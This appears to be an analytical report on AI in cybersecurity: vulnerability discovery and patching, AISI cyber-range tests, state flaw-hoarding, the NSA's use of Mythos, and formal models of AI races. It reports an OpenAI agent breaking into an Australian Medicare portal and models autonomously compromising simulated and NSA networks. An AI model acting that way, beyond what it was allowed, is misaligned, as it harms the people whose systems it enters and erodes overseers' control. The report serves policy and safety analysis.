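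Other AI laboratories have produced similar results. Google DeepMind announced in October 2025 that CodeMender, its AI agent for repairing software, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. A year later, OpenAI searched the core of Linux with an unreleased model. Hackaday reports that the model found 2,300 possible flaws and produced 948 working exploits for a standard desktop version of Linux, at roughly $1,279 each. All the exploits required the attacker to already have some access to the machine. OpenAI is reporting the flaws and submitting patches, starting with the most critical. During the ten-day search, other contributors patched more than 100 similar flaws. If each exploit relied on a different flaw, fixing all of those flaws at that pace would take about three months.

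Repairs go faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also controls the code. Companies used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the companies fixing their own software. The British government has also used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in its systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

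### How long patches take to reach machines

Gunnar Hellekson, a vice president at Red Hat, estimates in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) that large American companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical vulnerability. He also says that attackers now begin exploiting flaws an average of seven days before defenders know about them, and that this was already true before Mythos. The average can fall before discovery because some attackers use a flaw secretly for months. It presumably covers only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited. Garrity notes that attackers are using almost none of the flaws found through Glasswing.

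In Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H, an American health research agency, says that patching a vulnerability takes an average of 491 days in health care, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. She gave these figures in August 2025, so they do not show whether AI has since shortened the delay.

If a maintainer takes two weeks to write a patch and a hospital takes 491 days to install it, an AI system that wrote the patch instantly would shorten the total by less than 3%. Hospitals and utilities have good reasons for some of this delay. A scanner may be in use all day, and a power company may be able to stop a control system only during planned maintenance. A bad update can also do a lot of damage. In July 2024, one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals.

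Some old equipment cannot be patched, often because its manufacturer has stopped making patches. For such a machine, the number of usable flaws is the number that attackers find. In the example with 1,000 flaws, this number rises from 100 to 900 as attackers go from finding 10% to finding 90%, and defenders' discoveries do not reduce it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to cause a "patch wave", a rush of updates for newly discovered flaws. Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'* reports that the NCSC advises organisations to replace equipment they cannot bring back into support.

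### Can AI break into a well-defended network?

An attacker who finds a flaw still has to use it, move through the victim's network and reach something valuable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well advanced AI models can carry out these steps by having them attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended network.

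In December AISI published results from a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. The network had stronger security, and its designers had not planted a way to break in. GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of its target in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it could finish, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median time at 15.4 hours and median cost at $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

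Several conditions favoured the attacker:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- The network had automatic protection software, but no security team or AI system was watching for intruders and responding.
- Some of the protections built into Windows were off because they did not work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked any patches released since September 2026.
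- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no passwords.

The missing security team is probably the most important of these. A model that works for 15 hours may do many things an alert defender would notice. The setup error also makes the test weak evidence of how easily a model could get into such a network from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

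Other conditions made the test harder than many real attacks. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). The models also worked without human help, and skilled guidance might have improved their results. Haigh considers it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, but he does not think the test proves that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

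The AI's low cost may matter as much as its skill. At $168 per run, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 attempts. Small organisations have often been safe from skilled intruders because they were not worth the effort, and cheap automated attacks would remove much of that protection.

OpenAI can monitor how people use its models and block harmful requests. Nobody can do this reliably with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open-weight models comparable to Astra during 2027. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reports that Australia's signals intelligence agency no longer thinks it safe to assume that hostile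 groups will be many months behind the best models. The head start that restricted access gives defenders may therefore be shorter than the 491 days that health care organisations take to install a patch.

AISI tested only the attacker's side. A company could run the same model against its own network and fix the flaws it found, as AISI has done with its own research platform. A better test of the balance between attackers and defenders would give both sides the same model, let the defender go first, and vary how long the defender had to fix flaws.

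### Why defenders may win in the long run

The best argument that AI helps defenders is that a program has a limited number of flaws, and its developers can search for them before anyone else has a copy. A flaw removed before release never needs a patch, so it doesn't matter how slowly customers install updates. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and its developers find 90% of them before release. Attackers who find 90% of the remaining 100 can use 90 flaws. If the developers had instead found the same flaws after release, and 60% of systems had installed each patch, attackers who found 90% of the original 1,000 could have used about 414 against the average system.

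Defenders have other advantages. They usually have the original source code and know how their own networks should work. They can also add protections that limit the damage from undiscovered flaws. Firefox is a favourable case for defenders because Mozilla controls the code, writes the patches and sends automatic updates to most users.

Garfinkel and Dafoe agree that defenders would have a decisive advantage if they could find the large majority of their software's flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. That may be hard, because AI also helps people write far more software. But the same tools can check new code as it is written, so well-run companies have a good chance of succeeding. Aspen Digital's review of long-run measures of threats, vulnerabilities and damage offers some early evidence that defenders may finally be gaining, especially in software security.

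### Why the transition is dangerous

Better new software does little to protect the old software already in use. Developers are now finding flaws that have built up over decades, and each patch they publish can help attackers break into machines where it has not been installed. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, warned in April 2026 that attackers would benefit more in the near term because organisations had not designed their patching for this many flaws. Anthropic, which is more optimistic about the long run, also describes the period of rapid discovery and slow patching as a new risk.

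*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning to organisations that are slow to adopt new technology. These organisations face attackers with the latest AI but still depend on people to defend them. In the example with 1,000 flaws, if attackers improve to finding 90% of them while a defender still finds only 10%, the number of usable flaws rises from 90 to 810, even if the defender installs every patch. The transition may be safe for a large bank but not for a small water company.

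Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, has become more worried during 2026. Clarke's *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers* reports that, after the announcement of Mythos, Horne said AI did not yet threaten national security because the new models were exposing more vulnerabilities but not creating new kinds of attack. When he launched the agency's review of 2026, he warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents, according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*. He still held that AI had not created new ways to attack. These views are consistent because familiar attacks can do far more damage when they become common and easy to carry out.

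The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. Doing so would give attackers less time to exploit a flaw, but it leaves little time to check that an update is safe. That risk is acceptable where organisations can quickly undo a bad update. For a power station or an intensive care unit, a safer first step is often to disconnect the equipment from the internet, which protects it from many flaws at once without changing its software.

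Governments and companies are spending heavily to fix software flaws faster. In July 2026 the United States launched Gold Eagle, a programme to collect reports of vulnerabilities and speed up patching. IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to a project that identifies flaws and distributes tested patches. These efforts should help most with open-source software, where a handful of unpaid people may maintain a program that thousands of companies use. But a hospital whose scanner no longer receives updates will still need to replace it or keep it off the network, and AI does little to make a new scanner cheaper.

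## When does a state's use of AI in cyberspace calm its rivals, and when does it alarm them?

A state reassures its rivals most when it uses AI to repair software that everyone runs, and alarms them most when it uses AI to help intruders enter networks that a government would need in a war. Intelligence agencies can use the same model for both, and outsiders can rarely tell which one an agency is doing. AI probably reduces the value of keeping software flaws secret, but it also makes intrusions cheaper, faster and easier to misread.

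### Report a flaw or keep it?

An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can report it to the software's maintainers, who fix it for everyone, including the agency's rivals. Or the agency can keep the flaw secret and use it to spy or prepare an attack. Its own country's hospitals and ministries then stay vulnerable to anyone else who finds it.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and also helps protect American networks. It long justified leaving some security flaws unfixed with a doctrine called "nobody but us". As Che describes it in *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder*, the agency could leave a flaw open as long as no other country both knew about it and could exploit it.

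The doctrine failed badly in 2017. The NSA had used a flaw in Windows for years, and reportedly told Microsoft about it only after learning that someone had stolen its exploit. Microsoft published a patch in March, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released the exploit in April. In May, North Korean hackers used it in an attack called WannaCry. British hospitals that had not installed the patch had to turn patients away.

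The United States decides which software flaws to keep secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under rules the White House published in 2017, an agency submits a newly discovered flaw to a board with members from intelligence, military and civilian departments. The board considers how widely used the software is, how much harm the flaw could do, how useful it is for spying and how likely others are to find it. If members can't agree, they vote. Each year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

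The public sees little of the outcome. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence, reported in its *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, ten of them after reconsidering cases from earlier years. The intelligence agencies do not track how many of these flaws the software makers then patched. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* notes that ODNI should have published figures going back to 2018, and that some flaws never reach the board. Nobody outside government can say whether the 39 were most of the flaws the agencies had or a small fraction.

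Since September 2021, China has required companies doing business there to report software flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours of finding them. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before a patch exists. The Tribune's *What the PHP flaws tell us about China's cyber defence environment* compares China's rules with the European Union's, which set a 24-hour deadline but only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

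Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, found that the ministry shares the Chinese reports with the national emergency response centre, whose partners include a known military contractor and an office of the Ministry of State Security, a Chinese intelligence agency. The Ministry of State Security also runs its own database, to which 151 companies report at least 1,955 flaws a year. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (USCC, 2022), a report by a commission of the US Congress, concluded that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government.

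In late 2021 a researcher at Alibaba found one of the worst software flaws in a decade and reported it to the American non-profit that maintained the code, as international custom required, before telling the Chinese government. According to Che, the industry ministry punished Alibaba by suspending a partnership with it.

How much the rules have increased Chinese hacking is less certain. Microsoft thought they had probably led Chinese groups to use more unknown flaws, but Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. Che sees the rules as China's answer to "nobody but us", after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 exposed the NSA's hoarding of flaws. This creates another security dilemma, because the rules in turn give American agencies a reason to keep more flaws of their own.

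### What if a rival will find the same flaw?

Keeping a software flaw secret is safest if nobody else finds it. In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied about 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws each year. At that rate, a flaw has about a 75% chance of staying secret for five years.

Suppose a flaw is worth 1 unit a year to an agency for spying, but a rival who also had it would do 5 units of damage a year to the agency's own country. Keeping the flaw makes sense only while the chance that the rival has it is below 1 in 5. If the rival has a 5.7% chance of finding it each year, the agency can keep it for almost four years. If AI raises that chance to 50% a year, the agency can keep it for about four months.

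Nobody knows how much AI has raised the rate at which people independently find the same software flaw. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a critical flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. In another case, a researcher and Linux distributors agreed to keep a flaw secret for five days, but outsiders who had independently found the same class of flaw published it within hours.

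Some evidence suggests otherwise. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) reports that an AI system from Palo Alto Networks found 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects, and only 85 of them (0.6%) matched anything already documented. But public records don't include what intelligence agencies have found in secret. Agencies also mostly want flaws in the popular software their targets use, and other people search that software hardest.

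Microsoft's managers expected others to find many of the same flaws. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* describes a meeting in May 2026 at which they urged engineers to fix the flaws Mythos Preview had found. They wanted this done by the end of the month, when they thought the rest of the world would have caught up. In April alone, the model had found 231 critical or important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, almost six times as many as the whole US government disclosed in fiscal 2023. A board that debates flaws one at a time could hardly keep up with such numbers. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the United States must change how it decides which flaws to keep secret because AI will find so many.

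Disclosing one flaw achieves less when there are many others. If a rival has ten ways into a network, closing one barely helps, so officials who weigh each flaw separately could justify keeping all ten secret. The agency also gives up less by reporting a flaw if its AI can soon find another. A general rule of reporting nearly everything therefore looks better than deciding case by case, at least for software that the agency's own country depends on.

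But patching flaws faster could also encourage more hacking. An agency that expects a flaw to be patched within weeks cannot save it for a crisis, so it has to break in now and install hidden access that will survive the patch. AI could therefore shrink the stockpiles of secret flaws while increasing the number of intrusions in peacetime.

### Why spying looks like sabotage

An intruder who wants to copy a power company's files and one who wants to shut the company down start with the same steps. Both have to break in, gain an administrator's rights and install code that lets them return. The destructive command may come months later or never, so a defender who finds the code can often work out what it could do but not what its owner intended. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan writes that states also break into foreign networks for defensive reasons, such as learning how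 a rival attacks, and that the victim may still see a threat.

Analysts sometimes infer a cyber intrusion's purpose from its target. American officials see the Chinese campaign Salt Typhoon, which entered telephone companies, mainly as spying. They see Volt Typhoon, which entered power and water systems, as preparation for sabotage, partly because those networks held little worth stealing. China denies involvement. The inference about Volt Typhoon is reasonable, but the same reasoning would not work for a military communications network, which is valuable to both spies and saboteurs.

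Nuclear command networks are the most dangerous case. A government has good reason to look inside a rival's network to see whether the rival is preparing to launch. But the rival may conclude that the intruder is about to block its launch orders, and that it must use its weapons while it can.

Suppose that in peacetime only 1 in 100 such intrusions is preparation for an attack. If the code looks the same whatever its purpose, examining it does not change the odds, and the defender can stay fairly calm. In a crisis, the defender may think that 30 in 100 are, so the same code would mean a 30% chance that the defender's nuclear forces were about to lose contact with their leaders. Removing the code would not settle the matter, because the defender could not be sure of having found all of it.

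An intruder may also reach nuclear systems by accident, since these systems often share equipment with conventional forces. AI agents add to this danger because an agent that chooses its own route may go somewhere its operators never considered. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race* reports that the US government has discussed with AI companies how to review new models for risks, including those to communications networks linked to nuclear weapons. The review would not cover open-weight models.

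So far, cyber intrusions have rarely escalated. In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, Lonergan and Lonergan (2023) argue that this is partly because cyberattacks are hard to time and usually have limited effects. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the risk of escalation among the defender's advantages, presumably because it gives attackers a reason to hold back. AI may make attacks easier to time, because a government can strike when it wants if its AI agent needs hours instead of months to prepare an attack. AI may also help defenders analyse suspicious code before their leaders react to it.

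### The NSA's use of Mythos

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model, but it was unclear whether they took part in operations. Hindustan Times, citing the New York Times, later reported that the NSA was testing Mythos on American military networks and searching for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. In some tests, the NSA examined whether the model could hack highly protected foreign networks.

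The work continued while the Pentagon was trying to stop using Anthropic's products. A former senior official told the New York Times that giving up Mythos completely would be like "unilateral disarmament".

This argument is strong for American networks, because rivals will look for flaws in them whatever the NSA does. Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026) cites a Google report that groups linked to China and North Korea are pursuing AI for this purpose. The argument is weaker for foreign networks. If the United States stopped looking for flaws in those, it would lose intelligence and options for attack, but American hospitals and bases would be no easier to hack. Mediafax's *Modelul AI care îngrijorează guvernele ajunge în mâinile serviciilor SUA* cites a source close to Anthropic who argued that stronger defences require offensive capabilities, because rivals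 could build similar tools. That is a good reason for a state to attack its own networks with the best model available, but it can do so without breaking into other states' networks.

Rivals may hear only about the threatening part of the programme. Antipov (2026), in *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*, told readers of a Russian security site that the NSA was secretly testing Mythos on the networks of Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. The headline did not mention that the NSA was also testing it on American networks.

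The US government also briefly treated access to the models as a security risk. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most powerful models. The Czech technology site Letem světem Applem reports in *AI prolomila systémy NSA během několika hodin?* (2026) that the company could not check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models worldwide.

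Days later, Senator Mark Warner quoted the head of the NSA, General Joshua Rudd, as saying that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised test. The Czech article links the order to this test, although the government gave no reason at the time. It notes that the model worked in a closed test environment alongside other specialised tools, so the test does not show that an outsider could do the same. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the restrictions had reached parts of the NSA by 24 June.

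An order that restricts access by nationality cuts off allied defenders along with hostile hackers. Anthropic had recently extended access to Mythos to 150 organisations in 15 countries, to help them find flaws in their own systems. A rival could also take the order as a sign that Washington saw the model as a weapon, and speed up its own efforts.

### When an accident looks like an attack

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for data on Medicare, the public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

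Australia is a close American ally, and nobody seriously suggested that Washington had ordered the breach. If China's security services had found an American company's AI agent inside a Chinese health database, they would have had far less reason to assume an accident, because they would have known that American intelligence uses similar models to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Even if the US government had known nothing about the breach, its denial would have sounded much like a false one.

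Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how the US or China would assure the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack. The two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but it helps only if the government using it knows what happened, and it can't know if a company waits three months to report a breach. Quick reporting and complete records of what an agent did would give a government some evidence for its denial, although a suspicious rival might think the records were fake.

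### Measures that protect without threatening

Repairing shared software is the best-tested way to protect people without threatening a rival. In August 2026, security researchers using AI models, including OpenAI's, reported two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by most of the world's websites. The maintainers published a fix on 21 October that both Chinese and American organisations could install. The Tribune reports that Tencent and Alibaba alerted their customers within hours.

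Secrecy had not fully protected anyone before the disclosure. Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow* reports that Amazon saw someone trying to exploit the flaws four days before they became public. A week after the disclosure, the United States had patched more than a quarter of its exposed services and China only 4%, according to Che. Since patches also help attackers, disclosure can leave a country that patches slowly worse off for a while. Sharing tools that install and test patches would therefore reassure rivals more than sharing the patches alone.

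Rivals also need to trust whoever collects the reports. Reporting to Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse for flaws found by AI, is voluntary, unlike reporting to the Chinese system. But Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists the Department of War (formerly Defense), which includes the NSA, among Gold Eagle's three managers. Chinese analysts could suspect Gold Eagle of passing flaws to American hackers, just as American analysts suspect China's database of supplying Chinese ones. A public rule that the NSA may not exploit flaws reported to Gold Eagle would help, though outsiders would struggle to verify compliance.

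New encryption protects secrets without giving anyone a way into a rival's network. In December 2026 American officials urged organisations to switch to it faster because of unpublished AI discoveries that affect current encryption, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". They warned everyone, including rivals, without explaining how to break the encryption. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discoveries.

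The warning is only partly reassuring. Replacing encryption takes years, and a government that has recorded a rival's messages can decrypt them later if it learns how. Rivals may also wonder how long American agencies knew about the weakness before disclosing it. Still, an agency that wanted only to exploit the weakness would have had good reason to keep it secret.

A state would send a stronger signal by warning a rival directly about flaws in the rival's power stations or water systems, because it would give up a chance to attack them. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) presents a paper that calls for governments, software makers and infrastructure operators to coordinate disclosure internationally. In 2015 a United Nations group that included American, Chinese and Russian experts had already agreed that states should encourage responsible reporting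 of flaws and should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The agreement is voluntary, and several of its supporters have since ignored it.

A rival may distrust such warnings. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that extremists might attack concerts, and President Putin dismissed the warnings as blackmail days before gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow. A warning can also put the sender at risk, since a flaw in a Chinese power station may also exist in an American one, and under China's rules the report could reach its intelligence services. It would be safer to tell the equipment's maker first and warn both countries' operators once a patch is ready.

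### Can better defence free a state to attack?

Strong cyber defences can make a state more willing to attack, much as the French forts in Jervis's example freed soldiers to attack elsewhere. A government may leave a rival's hospitals and banks alone because it expects retaliation against its own. If AI makes its networks very hard to hack, it has less reason to hold back.

Suppose a government expects to gain 10 from a cyberattack and to lose 15 when the rival retaliates, so it holds back. If it secures only its own networks and cuts the expected loss to 5, the attack becomes worthwhile. If shared patches protect both countries equally and cut both figures by two-thirds, the gain falls to about 3 and the loss to 5, so it still holds back. But if the rival installs the patches slowly and the gain falls only to 9, the attack becomes worthwhile again.

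The objection therefore gives a state good reason to help its rivals patch their systems, but little reason to leave its own hospitals exposed, since criminals attack hospitals whether or not governments deter each other. The objection applies less to nuclear command networks, because protecting them does not shield an attacker's cities from retaliation.

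## Why would states that fear an AI disaster still cut safety?

A state that greatly fears an AI disaster may still cut safety, mainly because it does not trust its rival to be careful. If the rival rushes, much of the danger exists whatever the state does, and being careful mostly means losing. Formal models show that this reasoning can trap two states in a race that both would prefer to avoid. Whether it does depends on how much haste improves the odds of winning, how bad a disaster would be and who would suffer from it.

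### A game with two states

Suppose two states are competing to field a powerful AI system, and winning is worth 100. Each state can be careful or hasty. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to win, but a hasty state beats a careful one 80% of the time. A careful winner never causes a disaster, while a hasty winner causes one 20% of the time. A disaster destroys the prize, and each state loses a further *D*.

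If only one state is hasty, the chance of a disaster is 16% (80% × 20%), and the hasty state has a 64% chance of winning without a disaster. The table shows what each state can expect on average.

| | Against a careful rival | Against a hasty rival |
|---|---|---|
| A careful state | 50 | 20 − 0.16*D* |
| A hasty state | 64 − 0.16*D* | 40 − 0.2*D* |

Two careful states always do better than two hasty ones, but whether they stay careful depends on *D*.

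- Below 87.5, haste pays whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both.
- Between 87.5 and 500, care pays against a careful rival and haste pays against a hasty one. Each state is careful only if it trusts the other to be.
- Above 500, care pays whatever the rival does.

The middle range is wide because haste adds much less danger when the rival is already hasty. It raises the chance of a disaster from zero to 16% against a careful rival, but only from 16% to 20% against a hasty one.

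The more states fear a disaster, the less they need to trust each other before being careful makes sense. If *D* is 100, a state should be careful only if it is at least 89% sure that its rival will be. That threshold falls to 40% if *D* is 200, and to about 7% if *D* is 400.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) and the online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* both deny that the competition for advanced AI is a prisoner's dilemma. The first argues that states may overestimate what they would gain by winning, and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people.) In the game above, much depends on the size of the prize relative to the disaster. If *D* is 300 and the prize is worth 100, the states need to trust each other. If the prize is worth only 50,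 both thresholds halve, and each state does better by taking care whatever its rival does.

Another assumption of the game is that a losing state only misses out on the prize. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. If they thought a rival's victory would be as bad as the disaster, even a 90% risk of disaster would look better than certain defeat.

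### More rivals, more hostility and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) contains the best-known formal model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, and its AI avoids a disaster with probability *s*. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, while a disaster leaves everyone with zero. Enmity between teams is measured by *e*. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

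If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose the same level of safety:

*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1

If every team knows all the capabilities, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the team in second place, *Δ*:

*s* = *Δ* / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

The second formula comes from the choice facing the team in second place. It could cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ* and win a prize worth about *s* − *Δ* on average, or it could let the leader win and get (1 − *e*) × *s*. It lets the leader win only if *s* is no higher than *Δ* / *e*, so a leader with a small lead has to cut safety almost to zero.

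The table applies these formulas with *μ* equal to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any capability | Average risk if everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More rivals, more enmity and more information all raise the risk in these examples. The effect of information is the most surprising. Without information, two teams with an enmity of 1 each choose a safety level of 0.5. With information, the leader chooses a higher level only if its lead is above 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the teams learn that the race is close and cut safety further.

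Capability can also make the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, explains that when *μ* is higher, reaching the same level of safety usually takes a smaller proportion of a team's score. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, raising *μ* from 1 to 2 cuts the risk from 50% to zero, and skill then has more influence on who wins than recklessness does.

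In the model, each team chooses its safety level once, and there is no way to punish a team that cheats. The model therefore fits a short race for one decisive technology better than it fits decades of military competition.

### When the state that is behind deploys first

*International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait while they learn to make it safer. It quotes two RAND researchers, Geist and Lohn, who think the risk is highest immediately after AI enables a new capability, such as tracking targets. They call this the "break-in period" and expect errors to become less likely afterwards. Intense competition gives states a reason to deploy before this period ends.

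The state that is behind often has the stronger reason, because waiting may let the leader win. Suppose it could win by deploying an unsafe system now. Let *V* be the value of winning, *L* the value of waiting and probably losing, and *D* the cost of a disaster. It gains by deploying if the risk of a disaster is below:

(*V* − *L*) / (*V* + *D*)

If a state values winning at 100, losing at 20 and a disaster at −300, it will accept any risk of disaster below 20% to win rather than lose. If it fears its rival so much that it values losing at −60, it will accept any risk below 40%.

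Safety research can therefore backfire. Suppose the leader will deploy only once its system is safe, while the state behind will accept up to a 20% risk of disaster. If that state's system has a 30% risk, it waits and no disaster happens. If researchers then cut the risk to 15%, it deploys, and the world faces a 15% risk instead of none. If they cut the risk to 1%, it also deploys, but the world faces only a 1% risk. Partial progress is the most dangerous kind here, although it still helps if the state was going to deploy anyway. A leader might share some discoveries to persuade the state behind to leave the race, a bargain that *IAEA Solution* (2022) analyses.

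### How much does haste help?

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) examines how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects spending on safety. An important factor is decisiveness, the extent to which better performance determines who wins. In the two-state game, the measure of decisiveness is the 80% chance that a hasty state beats a careful one. The next table shows the results when only that number changes.

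| Chance that a hasty state beats a careful one | Haste always pays if *D* is below | Care always pays if *D* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | never | 0 |
| 70% | 43 | 167 |
| 80% | 87.5 | 500 |
| 90% | 122 | 1,500 |

If rushing gives a state only a 60% chance of winning, being careful is the better choice, however mild a disaster would be. If rushing gives it a 90% chance, states need to trust each other to be careful, even if they think a disaster would be ten times as bad as winning would be good. Leaders who say AI will decide who dominates the world therefore make the race more dangerous if their rivals believe them.

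Revealing capabilities is most likely to help when the truth is less frightening than what each side imagines. A state that wrongly believes it is behind, as the United States did over missiles in the late 1950s, might cut safety to catch up with a rival it is ahead of. But if the two sides really are level, both might speed up if they learned this.

### Racing without a finish line

Three economic models from 2026 are about companies, but their logic extends to states that share the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) suggests its results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

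The model has two firms in a race with no finish line. Each firm can change how fast it advances at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the most advanced AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that, a disaster can happen at any time and end both firms' profits.

A firm's profit rises with its own progress at a rate *α* and falls with its rival's progress at a smaller rate *β*. The outcome depends on the disaster rate the firms would face if they raced.

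- Below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*), the firms race, and they cannot keep pace with safety research for good.
- Between that level and (1 − *g*) × *α*, they may either race or hold back to the pace of safety research, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − *g*) × *α*, constant racing is no longer stable, but holding back is.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The thresholds differ for much the same reason as in the two-state game. When both firms speed up, each loses part of its gain to the other's progress, but a firm that slows down while its rival races regardless gives up the whole benefit of its own progress. It will therefore slow down only if the danger is greater.

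An agreement to slow down is easier to keep if it starts before AI gets far ahead of safety research. Once AI is far ahead, the leader keeps racing because a long pause would cost it too much profit and leave it exposed to danger in the meantime.

Fudenberg and Koh also examine what happens if firms can hide their progress for a while. In the middle range, a firm that would otherwise hold back may cheat, because it can build a lead before its rival reacts. Restraint can survive longer periods of secrecy when the danger is greater. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant disaster rate, raising the disaster rate from 0.6 to 0.9 lets restraint survive secrecy that lasts about seven times as long.

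Fudenberg and Koh's result seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that information raised the risk. In their model, teams choose once, so they can use information only to decide how much safety to give up, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly, so they can also use it to catch a rival that cheats. Military competition usually lasts for years, which makes the second model more relevant to most of it. But a state that believes the next few months will decide everything is closer to the first model.

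### Racing for a prize that is not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of disaster. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though the expected harm from reaching AGI outweighs the expected benefit.

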